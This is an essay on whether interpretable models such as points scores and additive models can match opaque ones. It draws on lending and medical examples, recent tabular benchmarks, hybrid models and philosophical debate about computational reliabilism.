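In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Breiman also believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief.

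The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given class that predict almost as well as the best one. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, define it as

R(H, ε, S) = { h ∈ H : L(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(h*) }

Here H is the class of models, S is the data, L(h) is the share of cases in S that model h gets wrong, h* is the best model, and ε is a chosen margin. If the best model gets 150 of 1,000 loans wrong and ε is 0.02, the set contains every model that makes at most 153 errors.

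Noise here means that identical inputs can lead to different outcomes. Of two people with Ben's figures, one may repay and the other may fall ill and default. Noise tends to make the Rashomon set large. Suppose a model disagrees with the best one about 5% of applicants. If there is no noise and the best model is always right, each disagreement is a mistake and the error rate rises by 5 percentage points. With noise, perhaps 55% of those applicants behave as the best model predicts and 45% do the opposite. The error rate then rises by only 5% × (0.55 − 0.45), or half a percentage point, so many more models stay within the margin.

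Rudin also describes how noise leads analysts to choose from a simpler class of models, because flexible models learn random patterns in the training data and then do worse on new data. A larger share of the models in the simpler class perform about equally well.

Finally, simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. Suppose a good model's predicted risk rises with debt along a wavy curve. A smoother curve that stays close to it gives nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include every model within some distance of the wavy one, it probably includes the smooth one too.

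By this argument, noisy problems are likely to have an accurate simple model, but the lender's data isn't guaranteed to. That depends on whether simple models can come close to the complex ones, which the lender can only find out by trying. A model can also be mathematically simple but hard for a person to follow. For example, a polynomial of degree six is simpler than one of degree nine, but it wouldn't help Ana.

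When the Rashomon set is large, the lender also can't tell Ana that every good model would have refused her, because an equally accurate points table might have approved her.

### How a points score and an additive model work

Someone has to find the accurate simple model, which is harder than it sounds. Rudin's method is to search for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

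Size might be the number of rules or of rows in a points table, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point, which means classifying at least 10 more of 1,000 past loans correctly. Older programs add conditions one at a time and never reconsider the whole set, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do, as Rudin notes. Finding the best combination is computationally hard in general, but specialised software can now solve many practical cases.

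One points score that came out of such a search predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It gives one point each for two or more earlier arrests, for five or more, for an arrest under a local ordinance, and for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. The accompanying risk table follows the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

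A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%. With a score of 0, the predicted risk would be 26.9%.

The lender can convert its own points in the same way. Suppose 55 points correspond to its 8% limit and every 10 extra points halve the odds of default. Ana's 50 points then correspond to a default risk of 11.0%, Ben's 65 to 4.2%, and Carla's 70 to 3.0%.

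A points table has crude steps. In the lender's table, an applicant whose debt payments take 34.9% of income gets 20 points, and one at 35.1% gets 5. A generalised additive model replaces the steps with curves that an algorithm fits to the data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(time in job)

Here p is the risk of default, b is a starting value, and each function f depends on only one input. The developer can draw each function as a chart, and an applicant's risk follows from reading three values off the charts and adding them up. With invented curves, the three applicants would look like this:

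| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.75 | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| Debt payments | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.50 |
| Missed payments | +0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Time in job | 0.00 | −0.50 | +0.90 |
| Sum | −1.95 | −2.85 | −2.55 |
| Risk of default | 12.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |

These contributions are the model's actual computation, so the lender doesn't need a separate method to estimate them. The lender can see that the missed payment pushes Ana over the limit.

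A linear model can lose accuracy because it makes risk rise or fall with age at a constant rate, whereas the risk of reoffending drops with age and then levels off. Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because he compared complex models only with linear models and with decision trees built by a 1984 algorithm that did not optimise each tree as a whole.

A purely additive model can't express that a new job is a warning sign only for people with heavy debts, because each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. To capture such interactions, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, can include functions of two inputs, each of which a developer can display as a grid of colours. A few grids are readable, but a model with 300 curves and dozens of grids is much harder to read, even though each plot shows its term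 exactly.

### The older comparisons

The most famous evidence for simple models comes from predicting rearrest. CORELS, a program Rudin helped develop, produced a list of rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

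This shows that the courts didn't need a secret tool with 130 inputs, but it doesn't show much about whether complex models are more accurate. Experts designed COMPAS. It isn't a machine-learning model, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could follow it if the company disclosed it. So the comparison is between a public simple model and a secret one that may also be fairly simple. Rudin also found that interpretable methods predicted many kinds of reoffending about as accurately as standard machine-learning methods, which is better evidence on this question.

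Credit scoring has a similar history. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at the American company Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman in 2001 that he had tried many ways of making a scorecard more complex and none had improved it. On the same data, a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights did slightly worse than Hoadley's scorecard. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm and cites newer experiments on Fair Isaac's data. However, Hoadley's employer sold scorecards, and neural networks of that period were weak by current standards.

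Rudin came to favor interpretable models while working on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Engineers who could read the models found mistakes in the data and its underlying assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. This is a good reason to build an interpretable model during development but a weaker reason to deploy one, because a team could use it to clean the data and then train an 800-tree model on the result.

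### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Larger and more recent tests find a gap. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, which they picked by hand from 1,053. They rated the models with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. A model that is 400 points ahead should win on about 91% of comparisons. They tested most models both with default settings and after trying 200 other settings and combining the best:

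| Model | Type | Default | Tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Interpretable if short | 856 | 919 |
| EBM | Additive | 1202 | 1292 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1489 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1246 | 1569 |

With default settings, EBM and LightGBM perform about equally well. After tuning and combining models, LightGBM is 240 points ahead and should beat EBM about 80% of the time. EBM, an additive model, should beat the linear model about 90% of the time, which supports Rudin's point that "simple" covers very different models. The tuned EBM combines many additive models, so a strict assessor might not accept it as one readable model.

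Elo counts every win equally, however small the margin. Erickson and colleagues also measured the margins, and found that the best model's error on each dataset was on average 14.4% lower than EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. If the best model on a dataset ranked people by risk with an AUROC of 0.80, a model with EBM's average shortfall would reach about 0.77 and one with LightGBM's about 0.78. These differences are small for many uses.

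Since then the opaque models have improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. The lender would give it a table of past loans and a new application, and it would return a risk without the lender having to train anything. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a single pass through its model outperformed even tuned and combined rivals on TabArena. The model's successor came out four months later and has 220 million parameters. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives it a rating of 1866, against 1404 for LightGBM and 1394 for CatBoost, so it should beat LightGBM about 93% of the time.

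LightGBM's rating was 1532 in 2025. It later fell because stronger competitors joined, so ratings from the two years aren't comparable. Prior Labs' tables don't list EBM, an additive model, but it trailed the best models in 2025 and is presumably further behind now.

TabArena is also less suited to the lender's problem than to some others, because it includes only data that researchers can sensibly split at random, whereas the lender has to use earlier borrowers to predict next year's. On a benchmark that includes data split by time or by group, Prior Labs found that tuned neural networks still led on those data and on large datasets. Results also vary between datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than the boosted-tree program XGBoost on four medical datasets and lower on four others, with the largest deficits on two sets of intensive-care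 records.

The most relevant test for a lender is by Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. They ran 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the best average AUROC, 0.764, and CatBoost, the best conventional method, had 0.750. In a further test they cut nine large datasets down to different sizes:

| Loans in the dataset | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
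|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 | not quoted |

With 750 loans, boosted trees performed barely better than logistic regression, much as Rudin would predict. The foundation model outperformed both, perhaps because it has already learned from other tables and doesn't have to learn everything from 750 noisy cases. This result is a problem for the argument from noise, which concerns models that learn only from the data at hand.

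TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender with a fixed 8% limit on predicted default risk would approve more people than it intended unless it recalibrated the model first.

Baesens and colleagues didn't test additive models, though they cite earlier credit research in which interpretable methods often lost little accuracy. Neither their benchmark nor TabArena includes a three-row points table, so there is less evidence for models that short than for additive models in general.

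### What a small gap is worth

AUROC is also the average share of defaulters that a model catches across all possible rates of false alarms. If 60 of 1,000 applicants would default, a gain of 0.01 in AUROC therefore means catching 0.6 more of them on average. At 6,000 euros per default, that saves 3,600 euros per 1,000 applicants, or 360,000 euros a year for a lender with 100,000 applications. The gain could be larger or smaller at the false-alarm rate the lender actually uses. A large bank has an obvious reason to want these savings, but a small lender might spend more than it saves on maintaining the opaque model and answering complaints about it.

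Rudin makes two proposals for regulators. The stricter one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. How many models this would rule out depends on how large a difference in performance still counts as equal. If a difference of 0.01 counts, the rule would exclude many credit models, but with a smaller margin it would exclude few.

The milder proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Others could then judge whether any gain in accuracy justifies using the opaque model. A company could still skew the comparison by putting little effort into the interpretable model. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but an assessor could also train another interpretable model on the company's data and see whether it does better.

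### Hybrids and who gets the readable part

A lender might try to get both interpretability and accuracy by using rules for clear cases and an opaque model for the rest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example from the COMPAS data, in which three rules about age and previous crimes decide some cases and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) decides the others.

The lender could refuse anyone with two or more missed payments. It could approve anyone with no missed payments, debt payments below 35% of income and at least a year in their job. Everyone else would go to the opaque model, including Ana, who has one missed payment, Ben, who has high debts, and Carla, who has a new job. The applicants sent to it are often close cases, who have the most reason to dispute the result.

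The split can also favour some groups over others. If the rules decide 80% of applications from people over 40 but only 30% of those from people under 25, the gap in coverage is 50 percentage points. The lender's requirement of a year in the job could easily create such a gap.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured such gaps by age, gender and race on three datasets, using four methods of building hybrids. For each method they trained 10,010 models and kept those nearly as accurate as a reference model. They found substantial gaps in nearly all settings. In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, meaning the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. Gaps tended to be largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one of the methods on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants were generally less likely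 than others to get a decision from the rules.

To reduce the gaps, the researchers changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a gap above 5 percentage points in the training data. The gaps on new data shrank considerably, while accuracy hardly changed and the lists of rules grew only slightly. But the change didn't make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. Equally accurate hybrids still differed in which people their rules covered, so whether Ben gets a readable decision may depend on which hybrid the lender happened to train.

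### Images and text

None of this carries over directly to photographs or letters. A pixel means nothing on its own, so a points table over pixels would be useless. Rudin also excludes these problems from the argument about noise. A photograph that shows a chair always shows a chair, so the right answer isn't random, and far fewer models may do about equally well. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in vision and language.

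A loan application contains both kinds of problem. Extracting what Carla's covering letter says about her job is a task with a definite answer, and a large language model is good at it. Predicting whether she will repay is a noisy problem, and a simple model may do nearly as well as a complex one. This is another reason to use the opaque model only to extract facts and to base the decision on a points score.

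A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds a similar division into one network. The first part turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named. The second part receives only those scores and, in the simplest version, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. For a covering letter, the concepts might be "explains the missed payment", "expects a pay rise" and "mentions other debts". People have to label training examples with the concepts, and training penalises both wrong concept scores and wrong final answers. If the model gives Ana's letter a low score for "explains the missed payment" even though she explained it, a loan officer can correct the score and get a new result.

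The weakness of this design is leakage, which means that a concept score carries information unrelated to its label. This can happen because the score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. The network might give "expects a pay rise" a score of 0.91 for letters in formal language and 0.93 for letters with spelling mistakes. Both look like "yes" to a loan officer, but the second part of the network can use the difference to penalise poor spelling. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. A model given only the scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" could tell odd from even better than chance on images that showed neither digit.

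Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes this channel, but it can lower accuracy because the concepts rarely cover everything that matters. Another solution is to add a separate channel for whatever the named concepts miss and train the network to keep the two apart. The leftover information is then at least visible, though nobody knows what it means.

Li found that having language models predict from written explanations improved accuracy in tests on customer churn, patient survival and clicks. Li takes this as evidence that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy isn't fundamental. But the model that turns an explanation into a prediction is opaque, so the result doesn't show that an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one.

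### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs language model, applies the bottleneck idea to generating text. It scores tokens by adding up named concepts and a remainder. Labelling enough text by hand would have been impossible, so Madsen and colleagues built software that derived more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. The concept layer contains 4% of the model's parameters.

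To find out how the layer affects performance, they trained two types of model with and without it, varying the training computation by a factor of about 1,000. For each type, the layer worsened the scaling results by a small amount that stayed the same as the models grew. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. If this holds up, it contradicts the usual expectation that larger models are harder to understand.

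The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, so some of the gap may reflect less training rather than interpretability. The comparison with and without the layer better isolates the effect of interpretability on performance, but Guide Labs carried out both comparisons itself and chose the measures of interpretability.

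Steerling-8B is also far behind the strongest current language models. Training its 8 billion parameters on 1.35 trillion tokens took about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 above 10^26, more than 1,000 times as many. To conclude that a frontier model could have such a layer with the same small loss of accuracy, one would have to extrapolate beyond the range Guide Labs tested by at least the width of that range.

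## Can a system be trusted because it is reliable, without being understood?

Opaque models clearly lead at tasks such as reading letters and describing photographs. Someone who relies on one can't justify its output by pointing to a computation that a person has followed. Some philosophers reply that this kind of justification isn't necessary, because people have good reason to believe a system that has proved reliable, even if nobody understands it. Much of the debate concerns medicine, where doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain.

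### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks that in both cases good evidence that the drug worked was enough to justify prescribing it.

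Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people in this group developed lung cancer and died than in the comparison group.

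London contrasts medicine with bridge building. Engineers know enough about loads and materials that their explanation of why a bridge will stand is good evidence that it will. Medical knowledge of causes is much patchier, so a careful trial is better evidence than an explanation. London therefore wants regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks on which its accuracy has been tested, and to require trials that compare it with standard care and measure what happens to patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if there is no evidence of offsetting benefits.

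Lending resembles medicine more than bridge building, since nobody has a theory of default good enough to show whether Ana will repay. But London's argument depends on tests as strong as drug trials, and lenders rarely run them. A drug trial follows both the patients who get the drug and those who don't, whereas a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by approving 200 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject. If 12% of them defaulted, at a loss of 6,000 euros per default and a gain of 500 euros per good customer, the experiment would cost about 56,000 euros. The chemical in an aspirin tablet stays the same, but a lender's model can change, and the lender would have to repeat the experiment after each change.

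### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a general theory along these lines. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) compares two definitions of justified belief. Under the first, which he attributes to advocates of transparency, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reasons to believe that account. Under the second, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. Such a system produces true outputs most of the time, and its makers and users have followed practices that Durán calls reliability indicators.

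Durán defends the second definition and calls his view computational reliabilism. It builds on a theory that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people who see a cup in front of them are justified in believing it is there because eyesight is usually accurate about such things, even if they know nothing about the retina. The process must have this tendency over a suitable range of cases, so a predictor that got 20 loans right by luck would not qualify. For predicted probabilities, "true" has to mean something like "well calibrated", because a predicted risk of 9.1% can't be right or wrong about a single borrower.

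Durán distinguishes three kinds of reliability indicator:

| Kind | What it covers | Example for the lender's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Testing, data handling, treatment of errors, the record of similar methods | Error rates on last year's loans |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge and established theory built into the system | Credit analysts check that "income" means the same thing in every data source |
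| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities | Outside researchers repeat the tests and dispute the results |

His main example of the third kind is BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical data for new uses of drugs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. A preprint of the chapter, *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), reports that other doctors then warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. The first team largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. The critics could assess the output without understanding the algorithm because they knew how the drug worked. Ana's refusal is harder to assess in this way because no research community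 has independent knowledge of whether she will repay.

### Does transparency lead to a regress?

Durán and Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that transparency can't provide the justification its advocates want. Suppose the lender uses a second program to show which inputs led the predictor to refuse Ana. The second program may also be too complex to follow, and it could leave out important inputs. To justify believing it, the lender would need a third program, which would have the same problem.

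This objection is a good reason not to accept a LIME or SHAP explanation without testing it. But it doesn't apply to the points score, because anyone can add 20, 15 and 15 without a second program. It is also much weaker against a claim an auditor can test directly. If the auditor removes Ana's missed payment and the archived predictor returns 7.4%, the result comes from the predictor itself.

Computational reliabilism faces a similar regress. The lender believes its predictor is reliable because of a validation study, but that study depends on software, data and people whose reliability someone could also question. A strict reliabilist can answer that the belief is justified as long as the predictor is reliable, whether or not anyone can prove it, but this doesn't help a lender that has to convince an assessor. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational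 Results*, point out that computational reliabilism itself requires people to give reasons for considering a system reliable. Both approaches therefore have to stop at some check that people accept without further proof.

Durán's position on transparency has varied. In 2021 Durán and Jongsma called transparency necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability, although they also wrote that their theory doesn't require it. Durán's slides for a talk, *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, include the abstract of a paper that proposes completely abandoning the use of transparency to justify outputs.

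Durán also considers it circular to justify an output by citing the functions that computed it. It is circular if the aim is to prove the output correct, but people also use explanations to look for mistakes, by comparing them with facts from outside the model. If Ana's letter gives a missed payment as the reason and her bank statement shows that she paid on time, her objection is not circular.

### A network that sorted faces

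Durán uses a notorious case to argue that accuracy isn't the same as reliability. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend a neural network they trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men, of whom 730 were convicted or wanted.

Durán reports an accuracy of 0.954 and takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. In the original paper, however, 0.954 is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals. The network's accuracy was 89.51%, and calling every man a non-criminal would have been 61% accurate.

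Even if these figures held up, the network would be nearly useless for finding criminals. Wu and Zhang themselves calculated how many flagged men would be criminals, using a detection rate of 89%, a false-alarm rate of 7% and a crime rate of 0.36%. Of 100,000 men, the network would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the others, so only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals. Wu and Zhang oppose any practical use of their method.

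In Durán's view, the network performs well technically but lacks the other indicators. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to any research on either.

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) offers a simpler explanation for the high score. The photos of criminals came from the police and the others from the internet, so the network could have learned to recognise any consistent difference between the two sources without learning anything about criminals' faces. The paper identifies the same flaw in another study, which had reported 97% accuracy using a dataset in which all the "criminal" images were scans of printed mugshots and none of the others were.

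Wu and Zhang tested their network by assigning the labels at random, and it did no better than chance. This suggests that the network hadn't simply memorised the photos. But random labels also remove the link between a photo's label and its source, so a network that had only learned to recognise the source would have failed in the same way. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in cameras and image compression, but they couldn't control for social class and suspected that the network would have done worse if they had.

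Nobody had shown that this system was reliable, so the case doesn't show that people should sometimes disbelieve a reliable one. The test photos came from the same two sources as the training photos. Photos of both groups from a single source would have made a much better test, and London could accept that criticism without changing position. But researchers have to suspect a flaw before they can design a test for it. Examining what a model responds to can lead them to suspect one, as it did with the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves.

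### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. A more readable model learned rules from the same data, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received such good treatment that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive.

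Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, concluded that doctors need models they can read and correct. The original team had rejected the neural network despite its higher accuracy. They could have corrected it for asthma, but it might have learned other dangerous patterns nobody had noticed.

London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Using it to decide who needs that care would be a mistake, because that is a different question. London proposes defining the system's task precisely and testing the system on that task. Reading the model may even make matters worse if people mistake its associations for causes.

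London identifies the mistake correctly, but someone still has to notice it. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed it, because those with asthma would also have received intensive care. A trial that sent "low-risk" patients home could have revealed it, but patients might have died. Because the rule was readable, people could find the problem before anyone was in danger.

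For Durán, the case shows that technical performance and expert knowledge aren't enough. The model was statistically accurate, but doctors expected its predictions to assume that every patient received the same care. This description is reasonable, but the doctors could object only because they had seen what a model had learned.

The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its staff make monthly reminder calls to every borrower in a new job, and as a result these borrowers rarely default. The predictor would learn to associate a new job with low risk. If the lender then stopped the calls because these borrowers seemed safe, more of them would default.

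### When conditions change

A system that is reliable for one population may be unreliable for another. Durán accepts this and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It was reportedly successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses an even clearer case, the Ariane 5 rocket lost about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but Ariane 5 flew differently, which made the number too large. They couldn't have predicted this from the software's good record on the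 old rocket, but an engineer who knew how it stored the number could have checked whether the new rocket would exceed the limit.

Reliabilists can respond that users should keep testing a system as conditions change. This works well when errors show up quickly, but the lender may have to wait two years to learn that its predictor has stopped working.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised the related objection that a single serious error can destroy trust in a system even if it hardly affects the success rate. If a face-matching program identifies 9,999 suspects correctly and then wrongly places an innocent person at the scene of a murder, it is still right 99.99% of the time. Durán answers that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and proposes conditions for suspending or revising the judgement that a system is reliable. This is sensible, but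 people then have to find out what went wrong, which is harder with an opaque system.

### From a justified belief to a responsible decision

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable output is enough to justify acting on it. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When the predicted risk is high, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first.

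The same applies to Ana's 9.1% risk, even if the estimate is perfectly reliable. If a default costs the lender 6,000 euros and turning away a good customer costs it 500, it should refuse anyone whose risk is above 7.7%, including Ana. If the lender also counts a loss of 5,000 euros for each applicant who is wrongly refused, the limit rises to about 48% and Ana gets the loan.

Schmidt and Blatt, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argue that computational reliabilism pays too little attention to the people who use a system. Their example is a rescue robot that labels objects on a screen. When it displays "door, 100%", a beginner may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the robot's limits would be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects.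 A police officer needs to know about this limit before entering a contaminated laboratory, but doesn't need to know how the software computes the map.

They also argue that the required success rate should rise with the stakes. Someone who remembers that a bank is open on Saturdays can rely on memory if a mistake would mean a small fine at worst, but should check the opening hours if it would be disastrous. Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes change what a person knows or only what the person should do. Either way, the lender should demand more evidence for an agent that turns people down on its own than for one that only sorts the post.

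Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a "construction model", Schmidt and Blatt's term for a description of the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems its developers expect, and what the developers have done about them. This requires some transparency, but much less than following every computation would.

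This also gives a workable answer to the question of responsibility. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although many couldn't explain how a scanner works. The comparison is convincing as long as the doctors know when a scan is likely to mislead them. A loan officer who knows only that the agent is usually right doesn't know when it is likely to be wrong.

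### Grounds to contest a decision

If the lender tells Ana that its system is right 95% of the time, she still doesn't know whether it was wrong to reject her application. She also has no specific claim to dispute, which is why European law entitles her to an explanation.

Durán and Jongsma argue that patients need to discuss the possible treatments, the risks and their own values with a doctor, and that they can do this without knowing how the algorithm works. A system that offers only one treatment restricts the patient's choice even if it is fully transparent.

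This is a good answer for patients, who can usually decline a treatment and who share the doctor's interest in a correct diagnosis. Ana has no such choice, and the lender may profit from a policy that is unfair to her, so London's comparison with aspirin is less convincing for loans. The lender needs a reliable prediction and also owes Ana reasons. A reliabilist can accept this and still hold that reliability justifies the lender in believing the prediction.

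### Human experts are opaque too

Doctors and loan officers often can't say how they reached a judgement, and the reasons they give may be made up afterwards. Critics of strict rules for AI therefore see a double standard. London adds that doctors often rely on associations nobody else can inspect when they estimate how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, consider this a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether. But they note that it doesn't show an opaque system is as good as an interpretable one when both are available.

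Machines are easier to test than human experts, but their mistakes can affect more people. The lender can run the same 1,000 files through its agent ten times, whereas a loan officer would remember the files. Suppose one of 20 loan officers wrongly refuses 2% of the applicants they handle because of a personal prejudice. If the officers share the work equally, this affects 0.1% of all applicants. A predictor with the same fault that handles every application would wrongly refuse 2% of all applicants, and they may be unable to get a loan elsewhere if other lenders use the same predictor.

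### Accuracy that doesn't reach the patient

Hatherley and colleagues also challenge London on what benefits patients, arguing that an accurate tool doesn't help if doctors ignore it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing the program perform well. The aversion is more common among experts and when the program seems opaque.

Some invented numbers show how this could matter. Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on their own. An opaque tool is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only half of cases. An interpretable tool is right 92% of the time, and they follow it in nine cases out of ten:

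| Tool | Calculation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 85% | 90% |
| Interpretable | 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 85% | 91.3% |

The less accurate tool leads to better results. The calculation assumes that doctors are equally likely to follow a tool whether it is right or wrong, and that they are still right 85% of the time when they don't follow it. If they followed the opaque tool in half of cases, but only when it was right, they would be right 92.5% of the time, and the opaque tool would lead to better results.

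The result also depends heavily on how often doctors follow each tool. The opaque tool does better once they follow it in more than 63% of cases, which a hospital might achieve through training. Interpretability also might not make doctors follow a tool more often, since it did not do so in the apartment-price experiments. The argument does not apply to a lender that fully automates its decisions, because the lender follows the tool every time.

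### What refusing opaque systems could now cost

The difference in accuracy can be much larger than three percentage points. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which uses large language models, published in *Science* on 22 October. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

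If these differences carried over to real patients, a hospital that rejected the system would miss 33 correct diagnoses in every 100 typical emergency cases. Even if its doctors followed the system only half the time, they would be right in 63.5% of cases, under the same assumptions as before. An interpretable tool that they followed nine times out of ten would need to be about 65% accurate to do better. Hatherley and colleagues' argument could therefore still favour a much less accurate interpretable tool, if one exists.

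Simulated cases leave some questions open. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and leave things out, and laboratories sometimes mix up samples. Many patients who come to a hospital have nothing serious, so a system that looks for rare diseases could subject them to unnecessary tests. Hard cases from a journal can't show how often this would happen. The study also can't show whether doctors would accept the system's diagnoses or whether more patients would recover. London's standard would require a trial that compares the system with ordinary care and measures patients' health, and the Microsoft results are a strong reason to run one.

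## Explicit rules, knowledge bases and programs that check an opaque model's output

A trial can show how often a diagnostic system is right, but not whether a particular diagnosis is correct. For some tasks, a human-written program can check each answer, even if the system that produced it is opaque. Some researchers go further and want systems to derive their answers from explicit knowledge. This approach is older than modern machine learning, and by the 1970s it had led to a medical program that could display its reasoning on request.

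### How a rule system reasons

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford University to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It contained several hundred rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", based on what specialists knew. Engineers call such a program an expert system. Its knowledge base holds the rules and a separate inference engine applies them, so the same engine can work on infections or, with different rules, loans.

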